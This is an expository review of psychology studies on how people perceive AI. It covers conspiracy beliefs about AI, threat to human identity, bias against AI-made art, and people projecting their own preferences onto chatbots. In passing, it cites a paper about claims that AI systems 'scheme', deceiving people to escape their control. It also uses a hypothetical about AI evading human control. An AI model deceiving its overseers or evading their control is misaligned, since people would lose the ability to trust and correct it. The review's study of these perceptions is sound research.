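*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) measured beliefs more specific than the vague view that AI "may be harmful". These were conspiracy theories in which governments, corporations or AI itself plot against the public. In the first of three experiments, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an imaginary AI that recommends products in a shopping app. The descriptions varied in whether ShopWise needed its users' instructions and whether it was designed to serve its users' interests or its developers'. Participants then rated claims about ShopWise, such as that governments or corporations use it to collect personal information so that they can control society.

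Average agreement on a seven-point scale was 2.83 when ShopWise needed instructions and 3.74 when it didn't. It was 2.97 when ShopWise served its users and 3.61 when it served its developers. Similar effects appeared with a bank's chatbot, and again with ShopWise among 797 people in the United States and China.

An app that puts its developers' interests first is more likely to misuse its customers' data, so this description was evidence too. The researchers also say that their descriptions of autonomy involved privacy. Worrying about the control of society because of a pushy shopping app may still be an overreaction, but the averages stayed below the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole leaned toward rejecting the claims.

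Zhao and colleagues also surveyed 300 people about AI in general. Those who thought AI was more autonomous believed more of the conspiracy theories (a correlation of 0.32), but there was no detectable link with how intelligent they thought it was (0.09). Similarly, superior ability alone did not raise threat scores for the robots, so people seem to worry more about whether anyone controls a machine than about how intelligent it is.

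### A label on a basketball video

Autonomy and ability are both relevant to danger, so a better test of distortion would change only who or what people think they are dealing with. *When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that came close to this, with 138 participants, nearly all Italian. Each watched a nine-second video of a basketball shot and was told that either an AI system or a professional video maker had produced it. In the faulty AI video, the ball passed through the rim in a physically impossible way, while the faulty human video was shaky and pixelated. Participants who saw a flawless video all watched the same one, whichever label it had.

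The researchers adapted the two threat scales from the robot experiment. Identity threat averaged 4.20 among people who thought AI had made the video and 3.53 among those who thought a person had. Realistic threat did not differ significantly between the groups. The AI label also produced more negative emotions, averaging 2.65 rather than 1.88 on a seven-point scale.

The quality of the AI video made no significant difference to either kind of threat, although each version had only a few dozen viewers. If the label worked by showing people what AI can do, a flawless video should have been more threatening than one with an impossible ball.

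However, everyone answered questions about AI, including the people whose video was labeled as human-made. The AI label may simply have reminded people who saw it of worries they already had. The researchers also removed 37 people who gave the wrong answer when asked who had made the video. If those who misremembered the AI label differed from those who misremembered the human label, the remaining groups were no longer equivalent.

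### Scales that contain the conclusion

To show that feeling threatened makes people judge AI more dangerous, a researcher has to measure the feeling and the judgment separately. The realistic threat scale combines them, because a person who agrees that robots pose a direct threat to human safety has already judged robots to be dangerous. It would therefore be almost true by definition that people who score high on this scale think robots are dangerous.

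If we instead treat the scale as a rough measure of judged danger, Yogeeswaran and colleagues showed that an android with superior abilities makes people judge robots more dangerous. But the experiment would then have no measure of the feeling that supposedly caused that judgment. The scale also averages statements about safety with statements about jobs, so a participant who became more worried about unemployment but no more worried about being harmed would still get a higher score.

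The measures in a study of medical AI show how broadly researchers can use the word "threat". Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*, asked 330 people to consider a genetic screening service in which AI either produced the whole report or provided results for a doctor to evaluate. On a five-point scale, participants' willingness to use the service averaged 3.63 when AI worked alone and 4.05 when a doctor was involved.

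The researchers attributed the difference partly to realistic and symbolic threats to the individual. They measured realistic threat by asking whether the service would collect too much personal information or disclose it without permission, and symbolic threat by asking whether it would overlook what was special about the patient's condition. These are ordinary doubts about a medical service, and a patient might also have them about an overworked clinic staffed by people. Calling them outgroup threats adds a theory that the experiment did not test.

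The results of these studies also do not include risk estimates expressed as probabilities. Participants instead agreed or disagreed with statements, reported emotions, or rated how willing they were to support or use a technology.

### What a mediation model can show

Several of these researchers also argue that threat or anxiety explains the effects they found. They rely on mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In their first experiment, for example, Zhou and colleagues asked 446 people how willing they would be to have an operation involving human specialists alone, specialists assisted by AI, or an autonomous system in which an AI evaluated the plan and a robot operated. All participants read that the robot was as accurate as the specialists. On a five-point scale, average willingness was 4.47 for the human specialists, 3.85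 for the AI-assisted specialists and 3.40 for the autonomous system.

Participants also rated how nervous, worried and afraid they felt about the surgery. Compared with human specialists, the autonomous system raised this anxiety score by 0.649 points. Among people who had read the same description, each additional point of anxiety went with a drop in willingness of 0.285 points. The analysis multiplies the two numbers:

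effect through anxiety = 0.649 × (−0.285) ≈ −0.185

The total drop in willingness was about 1.07 points, so anxiety statistically accounted for 17% of it.

Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the first number is a causal effect of the description on anxiety. The second is only a correlation, since anxiety was not randomly assigned. Anxiety may have made some participants less willing to have the robot operate. Others may have decided against the robot for another reason, such as wanting a surgeon who could answer for a mistake, and then reported anxiety when asked to imagine the operation. A bad experience in hospital could also have caused both the anxiety and the reluctance. A model in which reluctance leads to anxiety would fit the data equally well.

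The anxiety that Zhou and colleagues call intergroup anxiety may not have had much to do with groups, either. People are also nervous about unfamiliar operations by human surgeons.

In the conspiracy studies, the supposed intermediate step was how much people thought AI threatened society. It is even harder to argue that this came before the belief it is meant to explain, because someone who believes that corporations use an app to control society has an obvious reason to think the app threatens society. The results also varied between experiments. With ShopWise, perceived threat accounted for part of the effect of autonomy but not for the effect of whose interests the app served. With the bank's chatbot it was the other way round, and in the last experiment perceived threat accounted for part of both effects. Zhao and colleagues pooled their data and concluded that the pattern held overall,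 but pooling does not show which belief came first.

Gabbiadini and colleagues estimated a longer chain, in which the AI label increased negative emotions, those emotions increased anxiety about dealing with AI, and the anxiety made people less willing to use it. Yet people who saw the AI label were not significantly less willing to use AI than the others. The chain could still exist if something else offset its effect. The researchers say they cannot establish the order of causes because they measured everything at the same point.

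An experimenter could avoid the problem by changing the feeling directly. Angela Bahns did this with immigrants by pairing the name of an unfamiliar country with unpleasant pictures. A similar study could invent two AI systems that do the same job and pair the name of one with pictures of snakes. Participants would then estimate how likely each system is to, for example, leak its users' medical records within a year. A higher estimate for the system paired with snakes would show that the feeling had distorted people's judgment of the risk.

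### Can the kinds of threat be separated?

The clearest case of distortion would be identity threat raising people's estimates of physical danger. Resenting a machine for writing good poetry, for example, is not evidence that the machine will kill anyone. To detect this distortion, researchers need to distinguish identity threat from realistic threat.

The existing scales do this poorly. Scores on the two had a correlation of 0.65 in the robot experiment and 0.80 in the basketball one. Even these figures are probably too low, since random error in people's answers weakens correlations. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities, where 1 would mean no random error:

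robot experiment: 0.65 ÷ √(0.82 × 0.91) ≈ 0.75

basketball experiment: 0.80 ÷ √(0.82 × 0.87) ≈ 0.95

In the second case, the scales for realistic threat and identity threat ranked people in almost the same order. Yogeeswaran and colleagues still regard the two threats as distinct. In their data, support for robotics research was more strongly related to realistic threat (−0.45) than to identity threat (−0.30).

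The basketball experiment, with 138 participants, was too small to rule out that identity threat causes realistic threat. The AI label significantly raised only identity threat, by almost half a standard deviation. If identity threat causes realistic threat, and this accounts for the whole correlation between them, realistic threat should have risen by a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The experiment could not rule out a rise of that size.

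People also mention both kinds of threat together when they aren't asked to rate them on a scale. Ferrari et al. describe a study in which 900 Japanese people commented freely on videos of humanoid robots and androids. Many feared that the robots would be used for evil and that their presence would threaten human relations and human identity.

A broader survey from Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, found that people who worried more about one AI issue tended to worry more about others. According to Travis M. in *Study Report*, 403 Americans rated their concern in October 2025 about 16 issues, including deepfakes, scams, job losses, romantic relationships with AI, autonomous weapons and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities). All 16 ratings correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single general factor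 accounted for about half the variance.

Travis M. presents the correlations and the general factor as two pieces of evidence for an overall level of concern, but the first nearly implies the second. If 16 ratings all had the same correlation *r* with one another, the largest factor would account for this share of the variance:

(1 + 15 × *r*) ÷ 16

With *r* at 0.48, the share is 51%.

A general factor could arise in several ways. Some people may have an overall dread of AI that affects their opinion of every issue, which would support the idea that feelings shape judgments of danger. Some may choose high numbers whenever a survey asks about concern. Others may hold a belief that gives them reason to worry about many harms at once, such as the belief that AI will become far more capable within a few years, which would make deepfakes, unemployment and superintelligence all more worrying. The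 survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first involves distorted judgment.

People distinguish between AI issues to some extent. Survey participants were much less concerned that AI systems might suffer than about any of the other 15 issues. More conservative participants were somewhat less concerned about inequality and discrimination caused by AI, but they were not less concerned about AI overall. The survey had no question about human uniqueness, so it offers only indirect evidence on whether identity threat is separate from other concerns about AI.

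More surveys of this kind are unlikely to settle the question. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) suggests that earlier studies of human groups gave mixed results because realistic and symbolic threats rise and fall together. The paper varies the two independently in a simulation that uses AI agents in place of people. Symbolic threat could drive hostility when there was little material danger, but it became secondary once the agents perceived a realistic threat. Simulated agents are weak evidence about human psychology, but researchers could use the same design with people.

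Researchers testing this would have to separate the effect of threat from the effect of learning what AI can do. An article about an AI system that wrote a prize-winning novel might threaten readers' sense of human uniqueness, but it would also inform them about AI's abilities. Every participant should therefore read about the same novel, and only half should also read a critic's opinion that nothing now sets humans apart. If that half gave a higher probability of an AI catastrophe, the news about the novel could not explain the difference.

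## Can a threat to human uniqueness make people underrate AI?

Identity threat could also make AI seem less dangerous. Someone who takes pride in human reasoning may react to a machine that seems to reason by insisting that it only copies. If they conclude that AI will never be able to do much, they may also expect it to do little harm.

According to social identity theory, people define themselves partly through their groups and want those groups to remain distinct. When an outgroup comes to share a trait that set the ingroup apart, people may redefine the ingroup around another trait, which psychologists call social creativity. They may also deny that the outgroup has the trait. A chess player who loses to a computer might decide that kindness makes people special, or might say that the computer doesn't understand chess. Denying that the computer understands chess lowers the player's opinion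 of what computers can do, but deciding that kindness makes people special need not.

### Changing what counts as human

In a 2023 paper, Santoro and Monin called one kind of redefinition the "AI effect." They had noticed that when the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, people tended to talk about what AI still couldn't do. They listed ten attributes that humans share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as holding beliefs and feeling love (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). About 800 people read an article about either trees or advances in AI, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. The researchers had also expected this group to rate the shared attributes lower, but it didn't.

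*Unity without uniformity* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that people in China stressed distinguishing traits after being reminded of generative AI, especially if they held more human-centred beliefs.

In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in three experiments on agency, the capacity to think and act, with 920 Chinese participants. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had scored highly on agency, 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little, and 80 read nothing. All then rated seven abilities, including planning and communication, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was lowest, at 4.65, among those who had read about high agency, compared with 5.20 for the low-agency group and 5.01 for those who had read nothing.

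This scale makes the result hard to interpret. A participant who decides that planning has become essential for robots will choose a lower number, even if she thinks it matters as much to humans as ever. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans, which may be why they found no such drop. Xu and colleagues suggest another reason: some of the shared attributes in earlier studies, such as doing computations, had never seemed especially human.

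The second experiment, with 350 people, also measured how strongly participants felt that robots were blurring the line between humans and machines. This feeling averaged 5.10 out of 7 after the high-agency text and 4.09 after the low-agency one. The high-agency text lowered ratings of agency by 0.42 points, and the sense of a blurred line statistically accounted for about a fifth of that drop. Ratings of the capacity to feel, such as having emotions and desires, did not change significantly.

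In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to manipulate the threat. Some of the 330 participants read that robots' behaviour was enough to show that they had humanlike agency, while the others read that it wasn't, because robots work in a fundamentally different way. The first group rated agency as less essential to humans than the second group did, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. But the texts made different claims about what robots are, so the first group may have given lower ratings because they believed what they read, rather than because they felt threatened.

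None of these findings show people denying that machines are capable. In the second experiment, people who had read about high agency rated robots' agency at 5.35 out of 7, compared with 3.37 in the other group, so they accepted the machines' abilities and changed their view of humans instead. Jacobs (2025), in *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, similarly found that after exposure to language models, people rated their own capacities to think and feel more highly but were less inclined to consider those capacities uniquely human.

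Redefining intelligence could still lower people's estimates of AI risk. The phrase "AI effect" has an older meaning, which Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson (2024), in *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence*, trace to computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Someone who thinks only a truly intelligent machine could be dangerous, and who stops counting each ability as intelligence once a machine has it, will always think the danger is far off.

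However, people can have good reasons to change their criteria for intelligence. In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 compares this to reaching a false summit and finding that the peak is higher than it looked from below. Many people once assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well. They learned from chess programs that it wouldn't, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test.

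### One painting with two labels

Experiments on art and writing come closer to measuring denial. Typically, everyone judges the same work, but some people believe that a person made it and others that AI did. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four such experiments with 1,708 people. Participants found an artwork less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as AI-made. The effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative.

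The penalty for work attributed to AI is common but varies in size. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, a meta-analysis by De Rooij, found that attributing art to AI had small negative effects on emotional reactions and a moderate one on judgments related to knowledge and meaning, with large differences between studies. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, found a penalty for creative writing attributed to AI across 16 preregistered experiments with about 27,000 participants.

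But people can rate a poem low and still think its maker is able. According to an account of the writing experiments published by Michigan Ross, a business school, people saw the machines' work as relatively inauthentic. Similarly, a buyer who discovers that her Vermeer is a forgery will value it less, though she may be very impressed by the forger's skill.

In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several causes of the penalty. In their first study, 60 students in China rated 80 paintings, all made with AI. Half were labeled "Created by AI" and half carried an invented artist's name. The students rated the supposedly human paintings higher for creativity, beauty and delicacy, and liked them more. Another group, who saw no labels, rated the two sets about equally. In later studies, the penalty grew when the researchers made participants feel that AI threatened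 human existence, and shrank when participants judged works by objective scientific criteria instead of artistic ones.

The finding about threat is some of the best evidence that a threat can make people rate AI's work lower. But fear for human existence differs from wounded pride in human uniqueness, and that fear could make people dislike everything connected with AI. The finding about scientific criteria suggests that the penalty may matter less for estimates of danger. People can dismiss a machine's painting as soulless more easily than they can dismiss its computer virus, because they can test whether the virus works.

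Judgments of reasoning are also more relevant to danger than judgments of beauty. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) found that people's scores for the logic of a text depended mainly on whether they thought AI could reason, and less on how the text was written. Those who doubted AI tended to overrate the logic of human texts, while those who believed in it tended to overrate AI's reasoning. These biases appeared even though the study did not manipulate threat.

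*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) links identity threat to denial more directly. In ten studies, people who saw relations between humans and AI as zero-sum felt a greater threat to human identity, and they responded by denying AI's competence and refusing to identify with it. Superior AI performance and greater overlap between AI and human tasks each strengthened the effect. Wang has published these results only as a conference abstract without numbers, so we cannot tell how much competence people denied.

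### From denial to a lower risk estimate

For identity threat to lower a risk estimate in this way, a person has to feel threatened, deny some of AI's present ability, expect less of AI in future as a result, and therefore expect less harm. If a harm cannot happen unless AI gains some ability, then:

probability of harm = probability that AI gains the ability × probability of harm if it does

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will become able to evade human control, and a 25% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, so her risk estimate is 10%. She then reads an essay claiming that nothing sets humans apart any more. The essay contains no new facts about AI, but it hurts her pride, and she starts to dismiss what AI can do. If she lowers the first probability to 20% as a result, bias alone has reduced her risk estimate to 5%.

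The same essay could also make her more suspicious of AI. If she raises the second probability from 25% to 50%, her overall estimate returns to 10%, and a researcher who asked only for that estimate would conclude that the essay had no effect. This possibility is plausible because identity threat usually accompanies greater perceived danger. *I, Robot* found that people who felt that a robot blurred the line between humans and machines also expected it to do more damage to people and their identity.

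Researchers may feel opposing pressures too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares claims that AI systems "scheme", or deceive people to escape their control, with earlier claims that apes had learned language. Both kinds of claim challenge human uniqueness, so people might be tempted to reject them. But the paper focuses more on the risk that researchers who worry about AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

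Experiments by Wang and by Zhang and colleagues give some support to the first step, from threat to denial. The next step, from denial to low expectations of future AI, is mostly conjecture. In the labelling experiments, people judged a finished work, and someone who finds a machine's painting dull today may still expect later machines to paint brilliantly.

The last step is reasonable, since a less capable system can do less of certain kinds of harm, but it is less clear that people reason this way. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel, 2025) provides relevant evidence from a preregistered experiment with 470 Americans. Some saw an AI-made picture labelled as a human artist's work, some saw the same kind of picture labelled as AI's work, and some saw no picture. On a seven-point scale, average appreciation was 4.93 with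 the human label and 4.32 with the AI label.

Yet the label had no detectable effect on how threatening people found AI. Realistic threat averaged 4.59 among those who saw the AI label, 4.50 with the human label and 4.55 with no picture. For identity threat, the averages were 3.73, 3.75 and 3.78. People can therefore rate AI's work lower without afterwards finding AI more or less threatening than others do.

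Among the 157 people who thought AI had made their picture, those who appreciated the picture less tended to score higher on realistic threat (a correlation of about −0.25). If dismissing AI's work were reassuring, they should have scored lower. One explanation is that people who dislike AI both belittle its work and fear its effects. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found a smaller penalty among students with more positive attitudes toward AI.

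Earlier studies also give reason to doubt the last step, that people who believe machines are less able will worry about them less. When Yogeeswaran and colleagues told people that robots could outperform humans, the claim alone did not significantly raise perceived threat, so doubting machines' abilities may not lower it. However, all of these outcomes were attitude scores, and people's probability estimates might respond differently.

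Denying AI's abilities could even raise estimates of some harms. A patient who thinks AI cannot really reason will expect it to make more wrong diagnoses. Someone who underrates AI might therefore worry too little about a loss of human control and too much about ordinary mistakes.

### When people have seen AI fail

People may also discount AI because they have seen it make mistakes. A lawyer whose chatbot invented a court case has evidence that it is unreliable, whether or not she feels that AI threatens human uniqueness.

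Past experience can lead people to rate a work lower when they think AI made it, even if the work is identical. Suppose a reader has found that poems by people usually deserve 6 out of 10 and poems by AI usually deserve 4. She reads a new poem that seems like an 8, but she is unsure of her taste, so she averages her impression with her past experience. She will rate the poem 7 if she thinks a person wrote it and 6 if she thinks AI did. This one-point gap is not necessarily a bias, because the label is evidence of the likely quality of a work that is hard to judge. The gap becomes an error if AI's poems have improved since she formed her opinion, which is a real danger because models change so quickly.

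The stronger penalty among people who think creativity is uniquely human does not settle which explanation is right. Someone who believes that machines cannot be creative will call a machine's painting uncreative even if they do not feel threatened by it. Wang found that superior performance by AI strengthens the defensive response. This is harder to explain by past failures, because people who were only generalising from AI's mistakes should think more highly of it when it succeeds.

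People may also underrate AI for a reason unrelated to threat. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people expect AI to find difficult what humans find difficult. In its experiments, ChatGPT's performance on maths problems did not correlate with how hard the problems were for people, but participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict it, even after seeing many results. Someone who makes this assumption and sees a chatbot fail at a sum a child could do may conclude that it can't do advanced mathematics. But if it solves a very hard problem, the same assumption will lead them to trust it too much with easy ones.

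### Testing whether threat lowers risk estimates

Researchers could also separate the effect of wounded pride from that of past experience by giving everyone the same evidence of AI's ability but different essays to read. One group would read that nothing now sets humans apart. A second would read that humans remain special because they love, grow old and die, which gives no information about what AI can do. A third might read an equally gloomy essay on another subject, to test whether a bad mood alone changes people's answers.

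Participants would then estimate how likely AI is to gain a specified ability by a certain year, how likely a specified harm is if it does, and how likely that harm is overall. These estimates would show whether threat lowers the first and raises the second. The researchers should also ask participants to predict a current model's score on a test it has already taken. Because the actual score is known, the researchers could tell whether threatened people underrate AI or merely overrate it less than everyone else.

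The effect on the overall probability could be tiny even if the theory is correct. Suppose the essay raises identity threat by one standard deviation, and each of the three later steps passes on 0.3 of the change before it:

change in the risk estimate = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 standard deviations

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need more than 21,000 people in each of the two main groups. Together, that is well over the total that Raj and colleagues recruited for all 16 of their experiments. Testing the steps separately would be more practical. For the last step, researchers could give half of the participants a real report that AI systems still struggle with some dangerous skill, then measure how much lower that half estimates the probability of the harm that depends on that skill than the other half does.

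## Do people assume that AI wants what they want?

People need some idea of an AI system's aims to predict what it will do, but few know how such systems work. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that people's own minds are an especially accessible reference point for interpreting other things. *Position* (2024), a paper on exaggerated claims about AI, cites work by Epley and others on how people judge unfamiliar agents by what they know of humans in general (anthropomorphic projection) or of themselves (self-projection).

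Neither kind of projection requires hostility toward AI. A shopkeeper who would never cheat a customer may assume that an AI sales assistant wouldn't either, so projection could make AI seem safer than it is.

### Predicting a chatbot's choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) measured both kinds of projection by paying people for correct predictions. The online experiment took place in January 2025 with 300 people in the United States.

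Participants first made nine choices for themselves, earning tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. Two of the choices were gambles, and one measured patience. In four others, participants decided how many of their tokens to give to a stranger. They also played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 80 tokens if both cooperate and 70 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 90 and the other earns 60. Defecting therefore earns a player 10 more tokens whatever the other player does. In the last problem, everyone picked a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average won a prize.

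Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen, on average, when it faced the same problems on behalf of a busy user. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned 100 tokens for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, but participants did not know this. Because the researchers knew the chatbot's actual choices, they could measure error as well as bias.

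### A formula for projection

He and colleagues describe a person's prediction with this formula:

predicted AI choice = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × (AI's choice − average human choice)

The number *ρ* (rho) measures self-projection. If *ρ* is 0, the person's own choice doesn't affect her prediction, and the higher it is, the more she expects the AI to share her tastes. *r* is the share of the AI's true deviation from the human average that she anticipates, so a lower *r* means more anthropomorphic projection. If her beliefs are correct, *ρ* is 0 and *r* is 1, and the formula gives the AI's actual choice.

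Suppose a woman would put 40 of her 100 tokens into a risky investment. People put in 50 on average, and the AI would put in 80. If her *ρ* is 0.4 and her *r* is 0.3, she predicts:

0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 + 30 + 9 = 55

She thinks the AI would invest 15 tokens more than she would, but it would actually invest 40 more. Her estimate is therefore 25 tokens too low, with 21 of those due to anthropomorphic projection (0.7 × 30) and 4 to self-projection (0.4 × 10).

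A man with the same *ρ* and *r* who would invest all 100 of his tokens would predict 79, which is almost exactly right. His prediction is closer than hers because his own preference happens to be closer to the AI's behaviour, even though he understands the AI no better than she does.

### How large the errors were

The table gives the average results for seven of the nine problems.

| Problem | Participants' own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | *r* | *ρ* |
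|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens wagered out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Tokens wagered out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Fewest tokens acceptable in 60 days instead of 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
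| Tokens given away out of 100, when the stranger gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The estimates of *r* imply that participants anticipated at most about a fifth of the difference between GPT-4o's choices and people's.

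For the first gamble, even that is too generous. GPT-4o wagered far less than people did, yet participants expected it to wager slightly more. The researchers' estimate of *r* ignores the direction of the error, and taking direction into account gives a negative number:

(36.5 − 32.0) ÷ (11.8 − 32.0) ≈ −0.22

Participants also expected the chatbot to share their personal tastes. The estimates of *ρ* were typically about 0.4 and statistically significant in every problem. For instance, a person who gave away 10 more tokens out of 100 than another person predicted, on average, that the AI would give about 3.5 more. These figures are probably too low, because people sometimes choose carelessly, which weakens the link between their choices and predictions. When He and colleagues corrected for this in the gambles and the giving problems, the estimates rose to between 0.41 and 0.55.

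Participants might have remembered their own answers and repeated them as predictions. To test this, the study included a giving problem with 200 tokens that participants had not faced themselves. People who had been generous in the other giving problems predicted that the chatbot would be generous in this one too, while their gambling choices had little relation to their predictions. This suggests that participants attributed a trait such as generosity to the chatbot, rather than just repeating a number they remembered.

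### Bias or a reasonable guess?

A low *r* is not necessarily a bias. Language models learn from human writing, so for someone who knows nothing about a chatbot, the average human choice is a sensible first guess.

The size of *r* also depends on which chatbot the researchers use as the standard. They gave the same problems to three other models and got very different answers. Out of 100 tokens, GPT-4o gave away 49, its smaller version GPT-4o-mini 31, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. The average prediction of about 32 was far too low for GPT-4o but almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini. In most cases, predictions were still closer to human choices than to the models' choices. He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect.

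Self-projection is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on what the AI does. If a gambler predicts that a chatbot will wager 80 tokens and a cautious saver predicts 20, at least one of them is badly wrong, whichever model they have in mind. Each could argue that their own choice is some evidence of what people do, and therefore of what a machine that learned from people will do. But it is evidence from only one person, and a weight of 0.4 is hard to justify for anyone who knows much else about how people behave.

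The correlation could also have a cause other than projection. A participant who thinks she has found the best answer to a problem will choose it and may expect any competent adviser to choose it too. This explanation is plausible for the guessing game, which has a logical solution, but less so for gifts to a stranger, where there is no correct amount.

### Experience does not seem to help

Participants who used generative AI at least two days a week projected about as much as the rest. Their estimated *ρ* was 0.06 lower, which was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval excluded reductions larger than 0.16. Paying subscribers did not differ from other participants, and people who had ever used a text chatbot projected slightly more than those who had not. Experienced users did not make more accurate predictions either.

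One likely reason is that ordinary use teaches people little about a chatbot's preferences. Someone who asks for recipes and help with emails never sees how it would gamble with her money. The comparison is also only a correlation, since the researchers did not assign anyone to use AI more.

The 33 participants who copied text from the study's pages made errors about 15% smaller than the others did. Some of them may have pasted the problem into a chatbot and looked at its answer, which would have helped them predict what a chatbot would choose.

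### People project onto one another too

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the choices of other people instead of a chatbot's. Self-projection was about as strong as it had been for the chatbot. On average across the problems, the estimate of *ρ* for AI was 87% of the estimate for humans.

Predictions about people were more accurate than predictions about machines. The new participants predicted that others would cooperate 56% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, and the actual rate was 55%. They predicted that others would give 24 tokens out of 100, and people gave 20. So people seem to apply much the same habit to humans and machines, but it misleads them more about machines, whose behavior can be far from the human average.

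This result does not fit well with the idea that people treat AI as a completely foreign group, because they would then have little reason to expect it to share their personal tastes. However, the two samples differed in age and took part eight months apart, so small differences between them may not mean much.

### Why projection leads to over-delegation

Projection matters when people decide what to hand over to an AI. Suppose the woman who would invest 40 tokens can either work out a decision herself, which takes effort, or let the AI decide, which takes none. In the researchers' model, her loss is the square of the gap between the decision and her ideal. She thinks the AI will miss her ideal by 15, a loss of 225, but it will miss by 40, a loss of 1,600. If the effort of deciding for herself is equivalent to a loss of 500, she should do so, but she will delegate and lose 1,100 more than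 she had to.

Both kinds of projection tend to make users see the AI's choice as closer to their own, so the model predicts that they will delegate too much.

It also means that a better-aligned AI can leave such users worse off. Suppose that all users want the same thing, that their *r* is 0.3, and that a user who makes a quick guess loses 100 on average. Studying the problem properly would take effort worth more than 100 to her. Her AI misses her ideal by 40, but she expects it to miss by 12, a loss of 144, so she makes her own guess and loses 100. A new version misses by only 30. She expects it to miss by 9, a loss of 81, so she delegates and actually loses 900. She now relies on the AI because it improved, although it is still much worse than her own guess. She would gain from delegating only if the AI missed by less than 10.

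People with unusual enough tastes can avoid this mistake. Suppose an AI always picks what the average person wants, and users have a *ρ* of 0.4, so they see only 60% of the gap between their ideal and the AI's choice. Delegating loses them the square of the true gap and guessing loses them 100, so they delegate only when the gap they see is below 10. A user whose ideal is 16 from the average sees a gap of 9.6, delegates and loses 256. A user whose ideal is 17 away sees a gap of 10.2, so she guesses and loses 100.

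He and colleagues did not let participants delegate anything, so these are consequences of a model, not observed behaviour. Dreyfuss and Raux did test delegation in *Human Learning about AI*, where they asked 117 participants to assign maths problems to a human or an AI. Humans solved the easy problems 78% of the time and the hard ones 23% of the time, while the AI solved both kinds 66% of the time, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. Yet after 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of those who dealt with a humanlike assistant chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". This is direct evidence of over-delegation, but it concerns what an AI can do rather than what it would prefer.

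### Generalising from right and wrong answers

People seem to project human preferences onto AI, and also a human pattern of abilities. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people draw such conclusions. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples, covering 79 kinds of task. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimates. When they did, they were sometimes wrong. For instance, after seeing a model work out an economic quantity correctly, people became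 more confident that it would answer a basic arithmetic question correctly, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to imitate people's revisions, and compared the resulting expectations with the real performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model that seemed more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who wanted to be 99% sure. The researchers conclude that larger models lead to overconfidence when mistakes are serious. But the differences in the 99% case were tiny, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1.

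A smaller comparison in the same paper separates projection from hostility. This time respondents knew that some answers came from humans and some from AI, but not which. When they saw one answer and predicted others from the same source, their confident predictions were right more often if the source was human. Dislike of AI cannot explain the difference, because respondents didn't know which they were judging. They apparently made their predictions the same way for both, and that way worked better for humans.

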